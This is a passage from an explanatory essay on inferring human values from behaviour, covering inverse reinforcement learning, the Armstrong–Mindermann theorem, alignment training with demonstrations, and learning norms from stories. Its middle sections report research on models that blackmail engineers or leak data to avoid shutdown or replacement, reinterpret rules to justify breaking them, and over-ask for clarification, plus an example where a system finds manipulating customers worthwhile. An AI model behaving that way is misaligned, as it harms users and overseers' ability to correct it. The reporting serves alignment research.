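Suppose the person in the earlier example, who smokes while wishing to quit, smokes on 90% of the occasions when they could. With β at 1, the noisily rational model puts the reward for smoking ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above the reward for not smoking, so the learner infers that the person values smoking.

Now suppose that a craving adds to the pull of a cigarette without adding to its value. If *v* is the value of smoking relative to not smoking and *c* is the strength of the craving, the record determines only their sum:

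$$v + c = 2.2$$

If the person has no craving, *v* is 2.2. If the craving is 3.2, *v* is −1 and the person would be better off not smoking. As with the peanuts, more data of the same kind would not distinguish between these cases, because a craving influences every choice in the same direction.

Some errors in the learner's model of a person change only the size of its estimates, while others can reverse its conclusion. If β is actually 2, the gap is 1.1 instead of 2.2, but smoking still has the higher estimated value. If the learner assumes a craving of 3 when the true figure is 3.2, it estimates the value of smoking as −0.8 instead of −1, and a helper using that estimate would still discourage smoking. If it assumes a craving of 2, the estimate becomes +0.2 and the helper would encourage smoking.

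The inferred reward is especially sensitive to small changes in how often a person takes an action they almost always take. Smoking on 99% of occasions implies a reward gap of 4.6, and smoking on 99.9% implies 6.9. An observer would hardly notice the difference, but it changes the inferred gap by 2.3, whereas an equal change from 50% to 50.9% changes it by less than 0.04. This is one way a small bias in behaviour can produce the very large errors that Hong and Bhatia proved possible.

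*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that behaviour determines the reward exactly, provided that someone already knows a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. In the smoking example, fixing the value of not smoking at zero would meet this condition and give smoking a value of exactly 2.2. But this value is unique only because the learner has already assumed how the person chooses, and it is wrong if the person has a craving that the assumption leaves out.

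### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and irrationality. They then assume, unrealistically and in the learner's favour, that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

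Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

Suppose someone smokes at every break, eats lunch at noon and tells friends they want to quit smoking. All four accounts in the table predict exactly these actions. The first three are the degenerate accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, and the last is what most people would conclude.

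| Account | How the person chooses | What the person values | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Always takes the best action | Whatever they do: one point for each action they take, none for any other | Supply cigarettes and lunch |
| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the worst action | The reverse: minus one point for each action they take | Prevent both smoking and lunch |
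| Indifferent | Follows fixed habits, whatever the reward | Nothing | Have no reason to do anything |
| Ordinary judgement | Acts sensibly, except when a craving wins | Lunch, and being free of cigarettes | Provide lunch and help them quit |

In physics, such a tie would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's two authors, notes that if a rival to general relativity made all the same predictions, either theory could be used to make them. But a helper has to act as well as predict, and it would act differently depending on which of these accounts it used.

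When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any such program into one that produces the person's behaviour, so no account's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three degenerate accounts each need only that program and a few extra lines, such as "give one point for whatever the person does", so they are about as simple as an account can be.

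Favouring simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it again before using it, adds a few symbols to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Ordinary languages can, though one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character long. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must contain precise facts about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem does not depend on it, because simplicity already can't distinguish someone's values from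 their opposite.

The theorem shows that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to identify people's values, not that those values are unknowable. People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observation alone, such as beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly. A developer has to build assumptions of this kind into the learner.

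### Assumptions that could settle the question

Researchers usually assume that people are nearly rational. This rules out the accounts in which people are anti-rational or indifferent, but not the one in which they are fully rational and want to do whatever they do. The assumption works tolerably well for taxi routes, but it wrongly implies that an unwilling smoker wants to smoke.

A poor fit can sometimes reveal that the assumption is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then looked for the rewards, randomness and patience that would best explain the driving if the driver had noticed everything. Even the best combination failed to capture the driving. This mismatch appeared only because the learner had a limited set of rewards to choose from. If it could have chosen any reward, it could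 have fitted the record by rewarding whatever the driver did.

A more ambitious idea is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. They started with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work a promising first attempt. A learner can also study tasks where the person's goal is known, learn what mistakes the person makes, and apply that knowledge where the goal is unknown. For example, researchers could pay people to win a simple game, see how far ahead they plan, and use the result to interpret their other decisions.

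Both versions rely on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. The first assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality, so it should work better for mild biases than for strong cravings. The second assumes that people go wrong in the same way whether or not researchers know the goal, but someone's short-sightedness in a game for small prizes may reveal little about how they handle cigarettes. Both assumptions are still narrower than near-rationality, and researchers can test the second on further tasks with known goals.

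A third option is to add other evidence, especially what people say they want. The smoker's statements support the account with the craving, and most people would accept them. Formally, however, speech is just more behaviour, and the fully rational account can explain it if the smoker values both smoking and telling friends they want to quit. Statements help only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say they value changes with details as small as the order of the questions. A developer can at least look for cases where people's statements conflict with their actions and examine those separately.

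Looking at how someone reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and chooses to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Nobody can yet read a human brain to tell which goal she has, but if Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as its labels meant what they appeared to mean.

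All these remedies become harder to apply when the system can shape the preferences it learns from, for instance through manipulative advertisements. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small doubt about people's real values can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a customer alone is worth 10. Creating a new desire and satisfying it is worth 9 if the desire isn't really the customer's own and 200 if it is. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the desire being genuine, the expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or about 10.9. This is more than 10, so the system manipulates the customer.

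### Inferring rewards for language models

Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews alignment from this angle, including the reward models that developers build from human data, which can be example answers as well as comparisons.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that copying and inferring are less distinct here than they look. Under standard assumptions, training a model to predict an expert's answers token by token is mathematically equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore extract a reward for each token from the trained model and use it for further training. This gets more out of the same demonstrations, but the theorem still applies. Because the equivalence treats the demonstrator as noisily rational, the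 extracted reward also favors the writer's verbal habits.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a reward that people can read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by a small set of features and trains a simple classifier to tell the expert's answers from the model's. The model then earns reward for answers that resemble the expert's. PARED improved results for models whether or not they had already imitated the examples, and it let a single model adapt to different audiences.

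A short list of features makes some distortions easier to spot. If experts write longer answers than the model and length is on the list, the classifier will reward length, and a developer can see that it does. But the classifier rewards whatever separates the two sets of answers, which may not be what makes the experts' answers good. It also can't reward a quality that isn't on the list.

### Choosing demonstrators

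Developers usually look for skilled demonstrators, but skilled people may still behave badly. Theoretical results on imitation guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert, and Foster and colleagues stress that they don't assume the expert's behaviour is optimal. A fast, experienced driver may also cut off cyclists. If pay depends on the number of trips, the most successful drivers may be those who cut cyclists off most often. A developer who wants both skill and good conduct has to check for them separately, for instance by having cyclists as well as passengers assess recordings of the driving.

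Experts also work under constraints that the learner can't see. A nurse may give a weaker painkiller because no doctor is available to prescribe a stronger one. A learner that sees only the treatment record might infer that the nurse prefers the weaker drug, and recommend it even when a doctor could prescribe the stronger one.

*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose the best route, and that their choices look random only because an observer can't see all their reasons. Ziebart and colleagues' method is a special case of this model, so the same formula can describe either a careless driver whose reasons are all visible or a perfect driver with some hidden reasons. A low β may therefore reflect the observer's ignorance more than the driver's mistakes. A learner that "corrects" these apparent mistakes could discard the expert's best judgements. It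 helps to record which options the expert really had, and to ask soon afterwards what they would have done without those limits.

Some demonstrators are still learning. Someone new to a city may take a slow road to work for weeks before finding a better one, and a system that weighs every trip equally would infer that they prefer the slow road. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two models of a person who improves. In one, the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in the other, their choices approach noisy rationality. They prove that some methods of inferring the person's preferences have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

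A developer could also record ordinary people instead of experts. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose this for teaching basic decency, such as not hurting bystanders. They assume that most human conduct is ethical whatever people are trying to achieve, so a system that fetches shopping could learn decency from recordings of people out for a walk. The system keeps its normal reward for the task. It also receives a penalty for doing things that people almost never do, if it is likelier than people to do them, and a bonus for doing things that people nearly always do, if it is less likely than people to do them.

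In one of their experiments, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. Sixteen babies lie in the room, five of them crying, but the task reward doesn't depend on them. There are 48,620 equally short routes. With the extra rewards, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the people it learned from did, because it could plan ahead.

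However, Wu and Lin simulated those people with random walks that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with a probability of 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn a rule that nearly everyone follows, but not whether real people behave that consistently. The robot's only input was its own position on the grid, so it learned which squares to avoid or visit and would have to relearn them if somebody moved the babies.

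The method assumes that common conduct is ethical, so it can reward bad behaviour and penalise good behaviour. It gives a bonus for speeding if nearly all drivers break the speed limit, and penalises a car that stops for a stranded motorist if nearly all of them drive past. It works well for rules that most people follow without effort, and is least reliable where doing the right thing is hard and therefore rare.

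Both experts and ordinary people may act differently when they know they are teaching. In the earlier example of a robot crossing a grid with a rug, someone who only wants to reach the other side might pass beside the rug, while someone showing the robot what to avoid might take a wide detour to make the point obvious. If the learner treats the detour as an ordinary choice, it will infer that the floor near the rug is also bad. If it assumes the person is teaching when they are only walking by, it may infer a meaning from an accidental step.

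People who know they are being observed may also follow rules they would otherwise bend. A driver who knows about the camera might stay under the speed limit all week. That recording is misleading about how people usually drive, but it may be better than a secret one as evidence of how the driver thinks people ought to drive. Developers should therefore record what the demonstrators knew and what they had been asked to show.

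## Writing demonstrations for a language model

A demonstration for a language model is a written exchange in which a request is followed by the answer the developer wants. Some demonstrations also contain standing instructions, several turns of conversation, or the use of tools such as an email account. Because a demonstration is written, it can include the reasons for an action, whereas a record of a taxi driver's routes shows only which roads the driver took. Whoever writes the answer has to decide whether to explain the right action or only show it.

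### Who writes the answers

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT also wrote some. For subjects such as law or medicine, a developer can hire professionals who know what a good answer contains. Models now write many demonstrations too, including most of those in the experiments below.

People hired to write may have a language model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text. The estimate is old, covers one task that suits models well, and is weak evidence about professionals under contract. But people paid by the piece still earn more if they finish faster, and models now write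 much better than they did in 2023, so a developer has no good reason to assume the problem has gone away.

If a nurse submits a chatbot's advice about a frightened patient as their own demonstration, the dataset attributes the chatbot's values to the nurse. Keystroke logs can reveal pasted text but are less likely to reveal text retyped from another screen. A developer can also pay writers by the hour, ask them to say when they used a model, and discuss a few answers with them.

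The origin of model-written answers can get lost. Developers often steer the writing model with a hidden instruction and delete that instruction before training, so the finished transcript doesn't show what shaped it. Anyone who later wants to trace a trained model's behaviour to its source will need the instruction, the name of the writing model and the earlier drafts.

Who writes the demonstrations also affects how capable the trained model is. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to keep operating. Either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself had rewritten the answers. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly but lowered the small model's accuracy on hard science questions more. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered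 accuracy, while those by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the small model's own. De la Fuente and Conmy infer that how closely the writing resembles the small model's own matters more than how capable the writer is.

In a larger experiment, Claude wrote the demonstrations for Qwen3-32B. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests from the start restored most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Adding those answers afterwards also restored accuracy but eroded the behaviour.

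### The right action and the reasons for it

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a goal. The tests were *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the action its developers consider wrong in 22% of the scenarios. This share is called the *misalignment rate*.

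The researchers first tried showing Sonnet 4 how to decline. They generated scenarios much like the test, had a model filter out the transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%, although the assistant did the right thing in every example.

They then generated new answers using hidden instructions. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to work openly within established rules, and to object to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The resulting answers contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Training on 85 million tokens of such data cut it to about 1%.

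Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In the one without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer on its goals and rejects sabotage in a single sentence. In the one with the instruction, an assistant that could alter performance data points out that this would falsify records. It agrees that the metric is unfair, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

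Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the hidden instruction may have changed the actions too, since the second assistant objects openly while the first only refrains. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of explaining a good decision from the effect of making a better one. A cleaner test would keep the action the same and vary only the explanation.

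De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to this with a deliberately trivial behaviour. They trained a small model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. After training on the examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", still produced 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Other irrelevant sentences produced lower figures, the lowest being 21.5%. Some of the benefit of adding a reason may therefore come from something other than its content. The statement about boxes is also closer to a rule than to a reason, because it doesn't explain why answers should be boxed.

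Their experiment on animal welfare used real reasons. One set of answers justified its advice by the animals' suffering, and another kept the recommendations but replaced most of that justification with practical considerations. Training on the first set led the model to express more concern for animals on new questions. We would expect this result if models learn from reasons, but the test scored how much concern the answers expressed. A model trained on text about suffering will probably write more about it whether or not its recommendations improve.

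### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In Anthropic's most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The dataset contains no honeypots. In one example, a security architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and asks how much of the network an automated system should be able to affect without approval. An earlier automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a figure, recommends finding out what went wrong last time, and suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse.

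Kutasov and colleagues made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts could address.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed the request and improved it, with guidance on quality. For example, real users seldom introduce themselves by name or set out their background in tidy paragraphs.
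5. A model answered the request under a hidden instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this advice reduced the misalignment rate as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts did. Leaving out the fourth step made no clear difference, and the rate was 2%. Leaving out the sixth raised the rate to 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%.

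The hidden instruction in the fifth step was therefore not enough, although a similar method had worked well on the honeypots. Perhaps even a rough answer helps when the training scenario resembles the test, while advice has to express a principle clearly before a model can apply it to its own conduct. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also removes the whole rewriting step, so it can't show which changes to the answers mattered. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes a similar process for Gemini, also identifies critique and rewriting as the most important stage. It advises developers on a tight budget to save their best model for that stage.

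The advice data also did better on a broader test. In an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on scenarios like those in a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, and developers can then no longer rely on the test to reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

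The advice data isn't entirely independent of the honeypot test either. Anthropic first told a model that the developers were worried about a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The training uses conversations while the test gives the model tools and a temptation, but their subjects overlap. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence that the training generalises.

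### What examples leave undetermined

A set of demonstrations can fit several values equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of the model Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents, which are texts that a model writes to serve as training data. One copy's documents explained a preference for cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordability, and the other's explained it by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

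The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, rather than just mention both in the same text.

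As with the smoker, more examples of the same kind would not settle the matter. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows what kind would. If *D* is the set of demonstrations, then

$$\frac{P(\text{America} \mid D)}{P(\text{affordability} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{America})}{P(\text{affordability})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{America})}{P(D \mid \text{affordability})}$$

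Suppose the documents leave a learner 90% sure that the demonstrations come from someone who cares about America and 10% sure that they come from someone who cares about affordability. A preference for cream cheese over Brie is equally likely under both values, so the learner stays at 90% however many such examples it sees. A choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap import is more informative. If a person who cares about affordability picks the import 90% of the time and a person who cares about America picks it 10% of the time, one demonstration of picking the import lowers the learner's confidence in America to 50%, and a second lowers it to 10%. Language models don't update in exactly this way, but the calculation suggests that a few examples where the two values favor different choices can outweigh many where they favor the same one.

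*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied models that assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. A large model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and lowest cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

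Baines and colleagues present this as a weakness of training on documents. It is also a reasonable interpretation of the demonstrations, because the profit motive explains all 8,192 of them and the charter fails to explain 164. The result gives people building datasets a reason to find cases where the intended value conflicts with its most likely rival, and to write demonstrations of those cases. These demonstrations need careful checking, since a few careless answers could do harm that thousands of good answers elsewhere could not repair. Asking the model about its values would not reveal the damage, because both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation.

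### Explaining the rules in advance

Li and colleagues also used documents to reduce misbehaviour. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. They tested each model by putting it in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

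| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with the reasoning written out | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone worked much less well than combining them with demonstrations. Training on the documents first also let the models reach the same performance with 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations. But Li and colleagues note that with enough demonstrations that include reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored close to zero with or without the documents, so they may add little for a developer who has plenty of good demonstrations. The specification covered the same subject as the test, as Anthropic's advice data did.

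The researchers then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions made the models behave better, but explanations worked better than subrules at stopping a model from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it, for instance by treating its own deletion as the kind of irreversible harm that the rule is supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

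Explanations don't reliably replace demonstrations, though. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Compliance with the five demonstrated clauses was close to perfect even in models that had never read about the charter. Developers should therefore demonstrate important rules as well as explain them.

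### How well the results hold up

Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later rewards contradict the values a model has learned. They used documents, demonstrations and rewards to teach a 20-billion-parameter model three versions of the same five rules. The first version gave no reasons for the rules. In the second, the stated reason was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule.

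All three versions learned to break the rule, and the reasons made little difference. In 92% of the models' harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rule did not apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for a model that had received the same rewards without learning the rules first.

This is evidence against the idea that any explanation will make a rule hold under pressure, but it is weaker evidence about good explanations. The third version told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which gives the model no reason to care about the person who gets hurt. The researchers also taught each version only once, to a single fairly small model, so chance could hide a real difference.

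Even training that doesn't reward bad behaviour can weaken what demonstrations taught. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models on ordinary requests. At the worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations lost 88% of its improvement, while the one trained on documents first lost 39%. They ran this experiment only once. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of teaching values through documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about AI tended to vanish once a model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The later training may explain part of the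 difference, since only Kutasov and colleagues used training that reinforced what the documents had taught.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their results come mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that details they didn't record may matter when other developers try the method. Google DeepMind's work with Gemini 3 Flash provides a partial check. Demonstrations written by a stronger Gemini model improved behaviour on all four of its safety tests, two of which required tools that the training conversations lacked. Documents helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

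The Gemini team also found that individually sensible demonstrations can together teach a bad habit. To encourage good judgement about when to act, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because it had seen too few examples where it shouldn't ask. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind.

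### A model as the author of its own values

In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the requests for advice and rewrote the answers that Sonnet 4 then learned from. People wrote the constitution, but Claude decided what it implied in each case. In the power-grid example, the assistant declined to name a figure and referred the decision to the operations teams, executives and possibly regulators, which was itself a judgement about how far people should trust automation. An engineer whose network is under attack might reasonably want a firmer answer.

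The method worked even though the model that wrote the demonstrations misbehaved in 22% of the honeypots. A model can evidently describe better conduct than it displays, at least when it is given the constitution and is considering someone else's dilemma. But when the researchers selected honeypot transcripts using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, the results were worse than with a prompt written for the task. They think this reward model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of what was appropriate in those situations.

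An error in how the model understands the constitution can go uncaught at every stage, because the same model, or a closely related one, writes the answer, revises it and often grades the result. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer would catch some of these errors. A developer can also give a sample of the requests to people who know the field and people the advice would affect, and ask them to write their own answers before they see the model's. Where their answers differ from the model's, the developer has to decide which answer the next model should learn.

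## Teaching everyday norms through stories

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech proposed that machines could learn ordinary conduct from stories. Developers write demonstrations especially for their models, but stories already exist in great numbers, and people wrote most of them for one another.

### The case for stories

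People learn from experience and from other people's accounts to queue at a pharmacy, ask for the medicine and pay before leaving. Few have ever read a rule telling them to do so. Riedl and Harrison call such knowledge tacit, meaning people use it without being able to spell it out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* quotes their list of what stories contain, including social protocols, examples of proper and improper behaviour, and ways of coping with adversity.

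Stories also have practical advantages over demonstrations. Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot usually has to perform it in the robot's surroundings, which can be hard for elderly or disabled people, as *Learning from Stories* (Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl) points out. A storyteller doesn't need to know what those surroundings are like. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Nahian and colleagues, 2019) adds that it is difficult to demonstrate *not* doing something. A story can include a thief, whereas a recording of an honest customer doesn't show that theft was an option the customer rejected.

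### From stories to a reward

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, turns stories about a task into a reward for acting as the characters do. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tests the method on a simulated errand in which an agent has to bring medicine home. The agent can visit a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. It needs money to buy a weak drug, and both money and a prescription to buy a strong one. A medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs. If it is rewarded only for bringing the drug home, it will tend to steal, because stealing takes the fewest steps.

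The full method has five steps:

1. Many people each write a story about the same errand. They use different words, skip steps and make mistakes.
2. A program groups sentences that mean the same thing into events, such as "withdraw money", and discards sentences that fit no group.
3. The program builds a *plot graph*, which records which events must come before others, which never occur in the same story, and which are optional.
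4. It lists every story the graph allows and arranges them as a branching tree. The agent's place in the tree shows how far it has got. Without this, it could collect rewards forever by walking in and out of a building.
5. Each time the agent reaches the next event in the tree, it earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event. Everything else costs it one point.

The agent then practises by trial and error, which lets it work out details that storytellers leave out, such as the route to the bank. In the pharmacy experiment, Harrison and Riedl skipped the first three steps and drew the graph by hand, producing one that allowed 213 stories. They also matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and went home. If both examinations failed, it bought the weak drug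 instead.

Harrison and colleagues then asked 83 people to watch replays in pairs and say which agent behaved more like a human. In 74 of 108 comparisons, people chose the story-trained agent over one rewarded only for bringing the drug home. Against an agent that copied how most human players did the errand, the story-trained agent won only 14 of 91 comparisons, lost 42 and tied the rest. Some of these judgements were noise, because when the first examination succeeded, these two agents did exactly the same things, yet people called one of them more humanlike in 12 of 33 comparisons.

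The more revealing test removed events from the tree one at a time, as could happen if a program failed to match a story sentence to an action. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either drug.

The agent steals when stealing gives it a higher total reward than buying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying the drug takes two steps, asking and paying, and that 60% of the stories include the purchase. Asking loses one point and paying earns six, so buying is worth five. Stealing, by taking the packet off the shelf, loses one point. If the purchase is missing from the tree, buying loses two points and stealing still loses one, so the agent steals. It had learned only that buying earned more reward, not that theft was wrong. The agent also stole when software wrongly matched "buy strong drugs"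 to both purchasing the drug and picking it up, unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step.

### A comic strip with the answers included

Quixote needs a set of stories for each task, but Frazier and colleagues wanted a system to learn general norms of conduct that it could apply to any task. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always misbehaves, so the character's name shows whether the behaviour is acceptable. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half of the sentences to tell Gallant's conduct from Goofus's.

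The best classifier classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the comic 81.8% of the time. Since the classifier did better than people, it has probably learned some of the comic's usual phrasing as well as its standards of good behaviour, so testing it on other text is more important.

The researchers also used *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. Five crowd workers labelled each event. The table compares the best classifier's accuracy on each source with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

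| Text | Always guessing the more common label | Trained on the comic only | Given some training on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comic | 51% | 91% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74% | 84% |
| Science fiction summaries | 63% | 73% | 87% |

The first column does not appear in the paper, but one can work it out from other figures that do. *Recall* is the share of acceptable events that the classifier identifies, and *precision* is the share of events it calls acceptable that really are. If *p* is the share of acceptable events in the data, then

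$$1 - \text{accuracy} = p\left[(1 - \text{recall}) + \text{recall}\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)\right]$$

For *Plotto*, accuracy was 0.741, precision 0.494 and recall 0.535. These figures imply that about 26% of the examples were acceptable, so always answering "unacceptable" would also be right about 74% of the time.

The classifier therefore learned less about *Plotto* from the comic than its 74% accuracy suggests. It did learn something, since its answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A developer using such a classifier on a new kind of text would probably still need to label some of that text first. A later paper by several of the same researchers reports accuracies of 83% and 85% without retraining, but the original results come close to those figures only after retraining.

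*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) returns to the comic with similar classifiers. One trained on 832 sentences scored 94%, but another trained on the 655 sentences that had usable pictures scored only 73%. The 177 extra sentences are very unlikely to explain so large a gap, so it is unclear how well a classifier can learn even the comic's own norms. A standard program for detecting positive and negative tone scored 62%, which at least suggests that the task takes more than noticing cheerful language.

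### Steering an agent with the classifier

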